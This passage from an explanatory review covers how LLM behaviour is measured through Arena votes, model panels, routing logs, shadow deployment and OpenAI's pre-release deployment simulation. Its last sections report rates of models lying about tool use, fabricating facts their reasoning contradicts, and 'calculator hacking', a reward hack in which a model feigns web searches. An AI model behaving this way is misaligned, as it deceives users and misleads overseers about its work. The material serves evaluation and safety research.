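to the user. The β terms are the user's tastes for each feature of style, L is the loss from an accuracy score below 10, and w is how much the user cares about accuracy. The constant δ_m covers whatever else makes model m's responses more or less popular. Both β and w vary with the prompt and between users. The full version has further terms, including one for how users differ in their taste for reasoning models. The user tends to pick the response with the higher U, or rejects both if neither is good enough.

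Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mostly at the low end of the scale. A user with average tastes would choose a response scoring 7 over an otherwise identical one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, but a 10 over a 7 in only 57%. A response one standard deviation longer than another would win 60% of the time. About 16% of users gave no weight to judged accuracy, although the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers.

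A feature such as emoji can matter to individual users without helping to predict votes. For a user with average tastes, emoji add 0.10 logits, so a response with emoji would beat an identical one without them 52% of the time. But the standard deviation across users is 0.99 logits, so the response with emoji would win 75% of the time with a user one standard deviation above the average and 29% with a user one below. Even if everyone notices that a model uses many emoji, this may help little in predicting how an unknown user will vote. However, Arena's data rarely link battles to the same person, so some of the apparent variation between users may be one user wanting different things on different days.

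More capable models may do well partly because voters reward accurate, well-formatted responses. In a simpler version of the choice model that ignores the content of responses, scoring ten points higher on a benchmark index is associated with a gain of 0.25 logits in popularity. That gain falls to 0.11 logits when the choice model includes style and accuracy. The analysis is only correlational.

Differences between the models' averages account for only 9% of the variance in individual responses' accuracy scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.9. Knowing which model wrote a response therefore helps only a little in predicting its score. The other 91% includes cases where one model does unusually well or badly on a particular prompt, so the models may still differ in ways their averages don't show. It also includes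 errors by the judge and the difficulty of the prompts, which affects all models. Separating these sources takes more than two responses per prompt.

### Ten responses to every prompt

Fradkin and colleagues therefore built a panel of 4,916 Arena prompts, each with responses from the same ten models. Six were American (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) and four were Chinese (Kimi K2, MiniMax M1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B). They kept the responses Arena had already recorded and generated the missing ones.

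A panel gets more comparisons from the same number of responses. With 105 models there are 5,460 possible pairs, so the 128,317 battles average about 24 per pair. The panel's ten models form 45 pairs, and every pair shares all 4,916 prompts. If the panel's 49,160 responses had come from battles between random pairs of these models, each pair would have shared only about 546 prompts. The panel has nine times as many prompts per pair, so the standard error of each difference is a third as large.

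The panel also makes it easier to see which model is unusual. Suppose A warns a user about a risk and B doesn't. With only these two responses, A might be overcautious or B might be careless. If the other eight models also warn the user, B is the exception, although the majority may still be wrong.

Finally, a panel measures every difference between models on the same mix of prompts, so the differences add up. If A is 3 points warmer than B and B is 2 points warmer than C, then A is exactly 5 points warmer than C. This may not hold in arena data, where A may have been compared with B in 2024 and with C in 2025, when people were asking for different things.

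If a panel is built later, the models may no longer run in the same way. Fradkin and colleagues first limited responses to 1,500 tokens (pieces of words), which cut off about one in five. They regenerated nearly all of these with a higher limit, but the provider had retired Grok 4 by then, so 19% of its responses still stop at 1,500 tokens. This may explain some of the differences between Grok 4 and the other models.

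### Repeated responses from one model

To measure the part played by chance, nine of the ten models answered 497 of the prompts five times each, with Grok 4 left out. Fradkin and colleagues used the choice model to calculate how much a user with average tastes would value each response, then divided the variance into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Role in a same-prompt comparison |
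|---|---|---|
| The prompt, which affects all models alike | 44% | Cancels out |
| The model's average over all prompts | 7.4% | Gives the average difference |
| The model's advantage on a particular prompt | 24% | Makes the difference vary between prompts |
| Repeated responses to the same prompt | 25% | Shrinks with more runs |

The largest part of the variation cancels out when models answer identical prompts. Of what remains, a model's overall average accounts for about 13%, and the rest is split almost evenly between its advantage on particular prompts and chance. These shares imply that the models' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.3 logits, so two typical models differ by about 0.4 logits on average. The difference between their responses to a single prompt varies around that 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.1 logits. If this difference follows a bell curve, the model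 that is better on average will give the better response to only about 65% of prompts.

A single response is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles a particular prompt. Its *reliability*, the share of prompt-specific variation that would persist if the models responded again, is 0.48. Averaging five responses would raise it to 0.82. With one response from each model, the model that won on a prompt also won on the average of the other runs 69% of the time.

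These figures describe how much a typical Arena voter would like the responses. The split might be different for warmth or refusals. For example, a model could be highly consistent between runs in what it refuses, even if the wording of its refusals varied.

Fradkin and colleagues used the same data to simulate several routers, comparing each with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular model in the panel. Choosing among different models beat choosing among repeated Gemini responses only when the router accounted for the individual user's tastes. When the router picked the response an average user would like best, it won 54% of the time with responses from all ten models and 56% with ten responses from Gemini. When it also accounted for the individual user's tastes, it won 65% of the time with the ten models and 61% with ten Gemini responses.

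A router that chooses a model from the prompt alone wins 50% of the time, no better than always using Gemini. Chance explains part of this failure. Models do have lasting differences on particular prompts, but even after allowing for chance, the router's predictions capture at most an eighth of them.

Some differences between models are also easy to change. Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini up to four short instructions based on a simulated user's tastes, such as to keep the answer short and avoid emoji. They collected no new votes, but their choice model predicts that the user would prefer the result to an ordinary Gemini response 68% of the time. Links account for 42% of the gain, and adding a link raises the predicted win rate whether or not the link works, so the true win rate may be lower. Still, much of what voters like in one model's style seems to be a default that short instructions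 can reproduce in another model.

### When two models are closely related

A company usually wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, and the ranking is least reliable for this comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the results of A against B and of B against C fix how often A should beat C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes for 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier k:

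ln( P / (1 − P) ) = k · (s_i − s_j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means that votes between two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. The researchers estimated it for three kinds of relatives, and again on a smaller dataset from 2025:

| Relationship | k, 2023–2024 votes | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
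| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B. The two models' results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%. The 2025 estimates are much less certain, but the two datasets are consistent with each other.

Similar models produce more decisive votes, as choice theorists have expected since the 1960s. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so the better one wins fairly reliably, while the choice between a symphony and a jazz record is mostly a matter of taste. Two versions of a model likewise share most of their quirks, which cancel when a user compares them. The same cancellation makes a paired comparison more precise. If the quirks of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 1/1.37² = 0.47 between the quirks of two versions.

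Similarity in wording and formatting predicted k better than similarity in meaning did, which fits this explanation. Votes between related versions also ended in a tie more often, 44% of the time compared with 35% for unrelated models. When comparing related models, users apparently either see no difference or see one and mostly agree on it.

Bakshi and colleagues had four model judges choose among three responses and tested the effect of adding a near-copy of one model. Over all prompts, the near-copy took votes mainly from the model it resembled. The cause of this pattern is less certain. On individual prompts the effect was smaller, and only two of the four judges showed it clearly. Similar models tended to do well on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the overall result.

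Correcting for k hardly changes the ranking. Scores move by 2.2 points on average and never by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The odds between siblings change more, since the uncorrected scores put them about 9% too close to even. Direct comparisons avoid this error. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes are enough to estimate the win rate between two siblings to within 3 points, and more votes improve the estimate. An estimate based on votes against other models stays 2.5 points off no matter how many votes it uses.

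### Which models appear, and in which version

Arena also decides which models people see. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million battles among 243 models and accused the platform of favouring large companies. They found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than its rivals. Arena has a financial interest too. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

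Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who makes them, to give users a better experience. Unequal sampling alone doesn't bias a comparison between two models, because users still can't choose which ones they get. But it leaves less popular models with fewer shared prompts and larger errors in their estimates. If a model is retired early, its responses come from an older mix of prompts than its successors' responses do.

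The second charge concerned private testing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unnamed variants that Meta tested on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. In their simulations, this gain is roughly 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and roughly 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

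The dispute depends on whether the variants really differ. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so Arena's 11 points could come from identical variants whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. New votes would remove that advantage. If the variants differ in substance, the winner is better at pleasing Arena's voters, and its advantage will last. Arena considers this a benefit because it has helped a company find its best model. For anyone studying how models behave, it means the published model was selected for its appeal to these voters on these prompts.

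Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, and it is right that this is ordinary noise, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. The test shows that a 17-point gap can appear between two models with this many votes even when they are identical. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were 38 points apart, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is more likely to be a real difference.

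Training on Arena's data could also make a model perform better on Arena than it does elsewhere. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result doesn't apply to its human votes. That is a fair objection to any claim about the ranking, but the experiment still suggests that a model can learn to do better on this kind of prompt without improving much elsewhere.

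The clearest mismatch between a tested model and the released one came in April 2025. Arena said the Llama 4 Maverick on its site was a version Meta had customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version to its site. Battles with the customized version are still valid comparisons on identical prompts, but they describe a different model from the one Meta released.

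Arena has since changed some of its rules. An earlier policy, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, gave the ten top-scoring models extra weight when selecting models for battles. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, typically gives publicly available models equal chances of selection, but raises the chances of new and leading models. Arena reweights battles when calculating scores to correct for unequal sampling, and it publishes a list of retired models. A company that offers a model on Arena before its release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they turn out to differ.

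Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time, but Arena did neither. Companies can still test as many variants as the system can handle and withdraw those they don't want. If they release a variant they tested in private, its score is preliminary until it receives enough new votes. The rules also let a company choose the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The same model may therefore respond differently on Arena than in the company's own app, where the instructions are often longer.

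## What can be learned from services that offer or route between many models?

Arena draws its models at random, but on most services that offer several models, either the user picks the model or a router does, usually based on the prompt. Each request then gets only one response, so any comparison has to correct for how prompts were assigned to models. A few services send the same request to several models at once, and only these directly produce responses to identical prompts.

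OpenRouter, a company that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, offers all three arrangements. It also supplies most of the public data on how people divide their requests between models.

### What people use each model for

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic in which users had chosen the model themselves. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, never saw the text of a prompt or response. They worked from records of the model, time and length of each request, plus topic labels that a Google classifier gave to about 0.25% of the traffic. The companies' models attracted very different work in 2025:

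| Company | Main uses, as a share of the company's tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds |
| Qwen | Programming, 40–60% |
| OpenAI (late 2025) | Programming and technology, 29% each |
| Google (late 2025) | Programming, about 18%, with a broad mix of other topics |

If a researcher counted warm responses in these logs, DeepSeek would probably beat Claude even if the two models behaved identically.

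The table counts tokens, but a study of behaviour usually counts responses. Programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If requests of that length account for 80% of a company's tokens, they make up only 50% to 57% of its requests.

Price also affects what people use a model for. For most of 2025, programming often accounted for over 80% of the tokens used on models from xAI, the maker of Grok. In late November, the share of roleplay, technology and academic work rose noticeably, just as some consumer apps began to offer an xAI model for free. Aubakirova and colleagues think the free access brought in many users who weren't developers.

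Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that customers also want different levels of capability for different tasks. In the 30 days to December 6, 2025, the models used for programming averaged 0.51 on a benchmark index, compared with 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimization and $0.17 for translation. No model led in every category. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of the tokens in December. A model's share of use therefore depends on users' tasks, the price and perhaps the maker's reputation, which makes it a poor guide to how the model behaves.

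Users also sort themselves among models over time. About 40% of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to a good fit between the model and those users' work. If people stay only with models that suit their work, each model's later logs will overrepresent the work it does well.

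Comparing two models within the same firm could avoid these problems, but few firms use two models heavily. Demirer and colleagues found that in any month more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others sent over 90% of their traffic to one. Comparing usage before and after an upgrade is more promising. New Claude Sonnet models took most of their traffic from older Sonnets, so the new version probably received much the same work that the old one had received a month earlier. This comparison should have less confounding than one between Claude and DeepSeek, although firms that upgrade early may differ from those that wait.

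### How a router divides the traffic

OpenRouter's Auto Router chooses a model for each request. According to OpenRouter, a fast model first rates eleven aspects of the request, including the kind of task, its difficulty and whether more reasoning would help. The router weighs these ratings against current prices, benchmark results and whether a model already has the conversation in its cache. It then picks a model and an amount of reasoning, so a comparison has to account for both.

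A router may switch models mid-conversation after a repeated error or a failed test. The second model then gets tasks the first one couldn't do, so it may fail often and look worse than the first even if it is better.

A router's choices are still easier to correct for than a user's, because the company running the router can store the inputs behind each choice, while a user may pick a model for reasons that the log doesn't record. But if a router always sends the same kind of request to the same model, there is no second model to compare. Correcting for its choices requires some randomness in them and a record of how likely each one was. OpenRouter gives developers who ask for it a record of the candidate models, the one the router chose and why, but its documentation doesn't mention a probability.

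OpenRouter's *Free Models Router* picks a model at random from the free models that support the features a request needs, such as the ability to read images. Each response includes the chosen model's name. A developer who used this router for an app could compare two models fairly on requests for which both were eligible. The list of free models changes often, so the developer would have to record it for each request.

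### Weighting by the probability of assignment

Suppose a router handles 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy prompts. It sends 90% of the hard prompts and 10% of the easy ones to model A, and the rest to model B. A researcher wants to know how often each model hedges, or expresses doubt about its answer.

| | Hedges on hard prompts | Hedges on easy prompts | Raw rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
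| Model A | 180 of 900 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 18.5% | 12.5% |
| Model B | 25 of 100 (25%) | 72 of 900 (8%) | 9.7% | 16.5% |

In the raw rates, A hedges nearly twice as often as B, although B hedges more on both kinds of prompt. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each response 1/π times, where π is the probability that the prompt would go to the model that answered it. An easy prompt had a one-in-ten chance of going to A, so each of A's responses to an easy prompt counts ten times. The estimated rate for model A over all n prompts is

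(1/n) · Σ Y_i / π_A(x_i)

where the sum runs over the prompts A answered, and Y_i is 1 if A hedged and 0 if it didn't. For A this gives (180/0.9 + 5/0.1) / 2,000 = 250/2,000, or 12.5%. For B it gives (25/0.1 + 72/0.9) / 2,000 = 330/2,000, or 16.5%. These are the rates one would expect if both models had answered all 2,000 prompts.

With the recorded routing probabilities, the researcher doesn't need to know which prompts were hard, or even that difficulty mattered. This is the main advantage over statistical adjustment. If the log lacks the probabilities, the researcher has to estimate them from the prompts, and unrecorded differences become a problem again.

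The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy. A's rate on easy prompts comes from only five hedged responses, and three more would raise its weighted rate from 12.5% to 14.0%. The standard error of the difference between A and B is about 2.6 points, so the 4-point difference isn't statistically significant. If the router had assigned every prompt to A or B with equal probability, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the difference would be significant. The 90/10 split needs about 2.8 times as many prompts as an even split for the same precision.

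Analysts often cap large weights to reduce this noise, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) lists such clipping among the common ways to stabilize the estimate. But clipping brings back some of the bias. In the example, capping weights at 5 and dividing each model's total by the sum of its weights would give A a rate of 15.0% and B a rate of 13.7%, which again puts the models in the wrong order.

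It is better to choose good selection probabilities before collecting the data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports a simulation with 10,000 options, where the aim is to estimate the average result of the best ten. Choosing evenly among all 10,000 often gave very inaccurate estimates in small samples. Choosing among the ten that looked best on rough prior estimates greatly reduced the error. Similarly, a service that spread 100,000 requests evenly over 650 models would give each model about 154, while choosing at random between only the two models of interest would give each about 50,000.

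### Prompts that never reach a model

Weighting fails if the router never sends some kind of prompt to one of the models. Suppose A still gets 90% of the hard prompts but none of the easy ones. A's probability of getting an easy prompt is now zero, so it has no responses to easy prompts to weight. The formula sums only over the prompts A answered, so it still gives 180/0.9 = 200 hedged responses out of 2,000, or 10%, which is what A's rate would be if it never hedged on an easy prompt.

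The log contains no data on how A handles easy prompts, so A's true average hedging rate could be from 10%, if it never hedges on them, to 60%, if it always does. Reporting such a range is called *partial identification*, and Frauen and colleagues suggest exploring it for routing data. The researcher can also limit the comparison to hard prompts, where A hedges on 20% and B on 25%. That result is sound, but it doesn't describe the whole prompt mix.

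Missing responses are an even bigger problem when a researcher uses A's text to estimate what B would have done. In principle, the researcher could reweight each of A's responses by how likely B was to write the same words. But if B were only 90% as likely as A to choose each word of a 200-word response, B's chance of writing the whole response would be less than a billionth of A's. *The Replay Gap* (2026) points out that this breaks the standard correction for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), because one model almost never writes what another would. Weighting is practical when the random choice is between a few models, but not when it is between all possible texts.

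### Adding predictions to the weights

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, combine weighting with predictions of the missing outcomes. Their method ranks models by people's votes, but the same idea works for hedging. A statistical model first uses the prompt to predict the probability h(x) that A will hedge. The researcher then corrects the average prediction with the responses A actually gave:

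(1/n) · [ Σ h(x_i) + Σ_A (Y_i − h(x_i)) / π_A(x_i) ]

The first sum runs over all the prompts and the second over those A answered. Suppose the prediction is 15% for every prompt, or 300 hedged responses out of 2,000. For the 900 hard prompts A answered, that means 135 hedged responses, but there were 180, so the correction is 45/0.9 = +50. For the 100 easy ones, it means 15, but there were 5, so the correction is −10/0.1 = −100. The total falls from 300 to 250, which is again 12.5%. Better predictions make the estimate less noisy, but even poor ones don't bias it if the probabilities are right.

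Predictions are especially useful when data are scarce. The researchers applied the method to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models, or about 174 prompts for each of the 190 model pairs. The resulting rankings mostly agreed with an earlier one. Nobody knows the true ranking, so simulations provide stronger evidence. With 1,000 simulated prompts, the method's 95% confidence intervals for a model's average win rate contained the true value 94% of the time. Intervals from predictions alone did so only 17% of the time, because they didn't account for errors in the predictions.

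The advice on collecting data may be the most useful part for routers. The method keeps every selection probability above a chosen minimum and collects more data on pairs about which people disagree. The second step made little difference in simulation, where the average error for win rates was 8% lower than with random collection, well within the margin of error. The minimum is essential, and a router could maintain one by replacing its choice with a coin toss between A and B on 10% of requests. Each model would then get at least 5% of every kind of prompt, but 5% of users would get the model the router considered worse for them.

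Very small probabilities still make the estimates unstable. The method also assumes that the choice of model depends only on recorded information, so it cannot correct for users picking a model for unrecorded reasons.

### Outages and fallbacks

When a service doesn't assign models at random, an outage may serve as a *natural experiment*, an unplanned event that assigns them almost as if by chance. Suppose model A goes down for an hour and an app sends its requests to model B instead. The app's users didn't choose B, and their requests are probably much like those of the hour before. Comparing B's responses during the outage with A's just before and after could give a fair estimate of how the models differ for that app's users.

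If one provider of a model fails, OpenRouter tries another provider of the same model. If all the providers fail, or if changing providers wouldn't fix the problem, as with a prompt that is too long for the model, OpenRouter switches to a different model if the developer has listed alternatives. Only this second step allows a comparison between models.

The reason for a switch affects which prompts the fallback model receives. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can trigger a switch by default, including downtime, rate limits, prompts that are too long and prompts flagged by a moderation filter. Downtime has little to do with the prompt, while length and moderation errors depend on it. Rate limits fall in between, because they are more common at busy times and among heavy users. Suppose model B receives 1,000 requests through fallbacks, 950 because of downtime and 50 because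 of moderation flags. If B refuses 2% of the first group and 60% of the second, its overall refusal rate will be 4.9%, more than twice its rate on ordinary requests.

A developer can separate these cases because OpenRouter can report which models and providers it tried for a request and the status of each attempt. Even a true outage gives an imperfect comparison. Some users, perhaps those with less urgent requests, give up and return later. Conversations already under way contain A's earlier responses, so only new conversations give a clean comparison. An hour's traffic from one app may come from only a few dozen people. Outages are useful for checking other estimates, but randomly assigning requests to models is much better.

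The choice of provider is a better experiment, though it can show only whether the same model behaves differently on different hosts, not how models compare. In 2025, OpenRouter described its default as a random choice among stable, low-cost providers, weighted by the inverse square of the price. If two providers charged $1 and $3 per million tokens, their probabilities would be 90% and 10%. The model's behavior might differ between them, since Demirer and colleagues note that hosts can change a model's numerical precision or limit how much text it can take in.

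### One request to several models

Sending every prompt to both models avoids all of this, but it requires two responses for every request. In the hedging example, the standard error would be at most 1.1 points, because each model would answer all 2,000 prompts. Matching that with logs split 90/10 would take about 11,000 prompts.

Some products already run several models on the same prompt, but mainly to produce a better answer. Fusion, which OpenRouter released in June 2026, sends a prompt to a panel of models in parallel, each able to search the web. A judge model then notes where the responses agree, contradict each other or miss something, and writes a single answer. Comparing the models requires their separate responses, because the judge's notes are selective and may leave out tone or hedging altogether.

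vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source version that organizations can run themselves. It records which models took part and what happened, most of which, vLLM argues, a hosted service hides. An organization that also stored each model's response would have a same-prompt comparison of its own traffic. Its prompt mix would be unusual, though, because panels are expensive and operators are likely to save them for harder requests.

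No public dataset appears to contain the separate panel responses from either product. There also seems to be no public log of routed requests that includes the prompts, the responses and the probability of each routing choice. Arena shows users two models' responses to the same request and has released some of them, so it remains the main public source of paired responses. Companies can also copy live requests to a second model whose responses users never see, but they rarely publish the results.

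## What does replaying real traffic through another model show?

*Shadow deployment* means sending a copy of each live request to a second model whose responses users never see. *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's account, describes the usual set-up. Software in front of the models copies every incoming request, and the current model answers the user. The *candidate*, the model a company is thinking of releasing, processes the copy after the user has an answer, so it adds no delay. Another component stores both responses with the request. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes the same arrangement for software in general.

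In a *replay*, a researcher removes the original response from a logged conversation and has another model write a replacement. In an *A/B test*, each user is randomly given one of the models and sees its responses. *Shadow Mode and Canary Deployment for ML Models* describes a cautious version of the A/B test, in which a company sends a small percentage of users to the new model, compares outcomes such as error rates with those of a control group, and automatically goes back to the old model if the new one does significantly worse.

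| | What both models share | What can differ | Users' reactions to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Each prompt, and nearly the same moment | Little besides the models | Unknown |
| Replay | Each prompt | The date, websites, files and software around the model | Unknown |
| A/B test | The period, and on average the kinds of users | The individual prompts | Known |

A shadow model gets a question about today's news on the same day as the current model. In a replay a month later, a web search may return different pages. The models in an A/B test run at the same time but serve different people, so they get different opening messages, though the mix is the same on average. The mix of later messages can differ between models, because people react to what each model writes.

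An A/B test is also less precise, because it can't pair the responses. In the earlier example of unrequested warnings, running both models on 10,000 prompts gave a standard error of 0.21 points. An A/B test that sent 5,000 prompts to each model would have a standard error of 0.45 points and would need about 4.4 times as many prompts to match the paired comparison. But an A/B test shows how people respond to the new model.

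Replay is the most flexible of these designs. Researchers can send the same stored prompts to any number of models, including models that didn't exist when people wrote the prompts, without exposing users to an untested model.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most detailed public study of replay is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI released in June 2026. They wanted to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave once people started using it.

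Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is the candidate. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from GPT-5.2's recent conversations. For each message they keep the *conversation prefix*, which here means everything up to and including that message, and delete the rest. GPT-5.4 then writes the next response. The share of these responses that show some behaviour c is

r_c(X→Y)

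where X is the model that writes the response and Y is the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore r_c(5.4→5.2), and the rate it tries to predict is r_c(5.4), the share of GPT-5.4's responses that show the behaviour in real use. In the terms used so far, r_c(X→Y) is a tendency of model X on the prompt mix of model Y.

An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list and freeze the instructions that a model judge uses to measure each behaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers apply the same judge and instructions to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts. For example, they forecast 25.1 hateful responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was 39.0.

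Each replay stops after one response. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. They come only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, outside apps and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

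The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 behaviours. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty, and include inventing a tool's results and claiming to be working in the background. For these nine, the judge also used the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded them before seeing the results. They filed the first set on March 6, before the release. After making the simulation more realistic, they filed new forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, but the revised forecasts still came too late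 to inform the decision to release the model.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%), close to chance. When behaviours that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover are included, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of the large changes.

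With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to almost 100%, if the cases are independent. A bigger problem is that the 1.5 threshold applies to the actual change, and before the release a company knows only the predicted one. On the published figures for disallowed content, the simulation's record is still useful but less impressive than 92%. It predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, it was right in 20, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

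Predicting the rate itself is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

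The researchers had registered a stricter test against this "no change" forecast. For each behaviour, they scored both forecasts by

loss = −[ K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p) ] / N

where p is the predicted rate, N is the number of responses they sampled after the release and K is the number that showed the behaviour. The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate K/N. The simulation had the lower loss on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (p-value 0.66). So the study gives no evidence that simulating GPT-5.4 was better overall than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2.

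Common behaviours dominate this average, so the result depends on a few of them:

| Rate per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools very well. It was badly wrong about fabricated facts, which the study defines as information a model presents as true even though its chain of thought indicates otherwise. If that behaviour were excluded, the simulation would have had the lower average loss.

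The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly built in, because a no-change forecast is by definition off by at least that much in the first group and by less in the second. Even so, a company mainly wants warning of large changes, which a no-change forecast can never provide.

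The simulation had a lower loss than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or earning reward in training in a way the developers didn't intend. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, so the method could have caught it before the release.

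Finding calculator hacking is the audit's only success so far, because the researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from this period. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. Assuming the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, it would almost certainly have found a new one with a rate of 3 per 100,000. Such a behaviour would have occurred about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with less than a 1% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

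OpenAI says these simulations can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour are better for finding such rare failures, though they can't show how often people will encounter them.

Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast. The simulation predicted that it would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, and it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. That gives r(5.4→5.4), which lets them split the error in two:

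r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [ r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) ]

The ratio r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4) is the *environment error*. Both rates use the same model and source of prompts, so a difference points to the technical set-up, such as a tool that works differently in the replay. The ratio r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) is the *prefix error*, which comes from using the old model's conversations instead of the new one's. The two errors can partly cancel.

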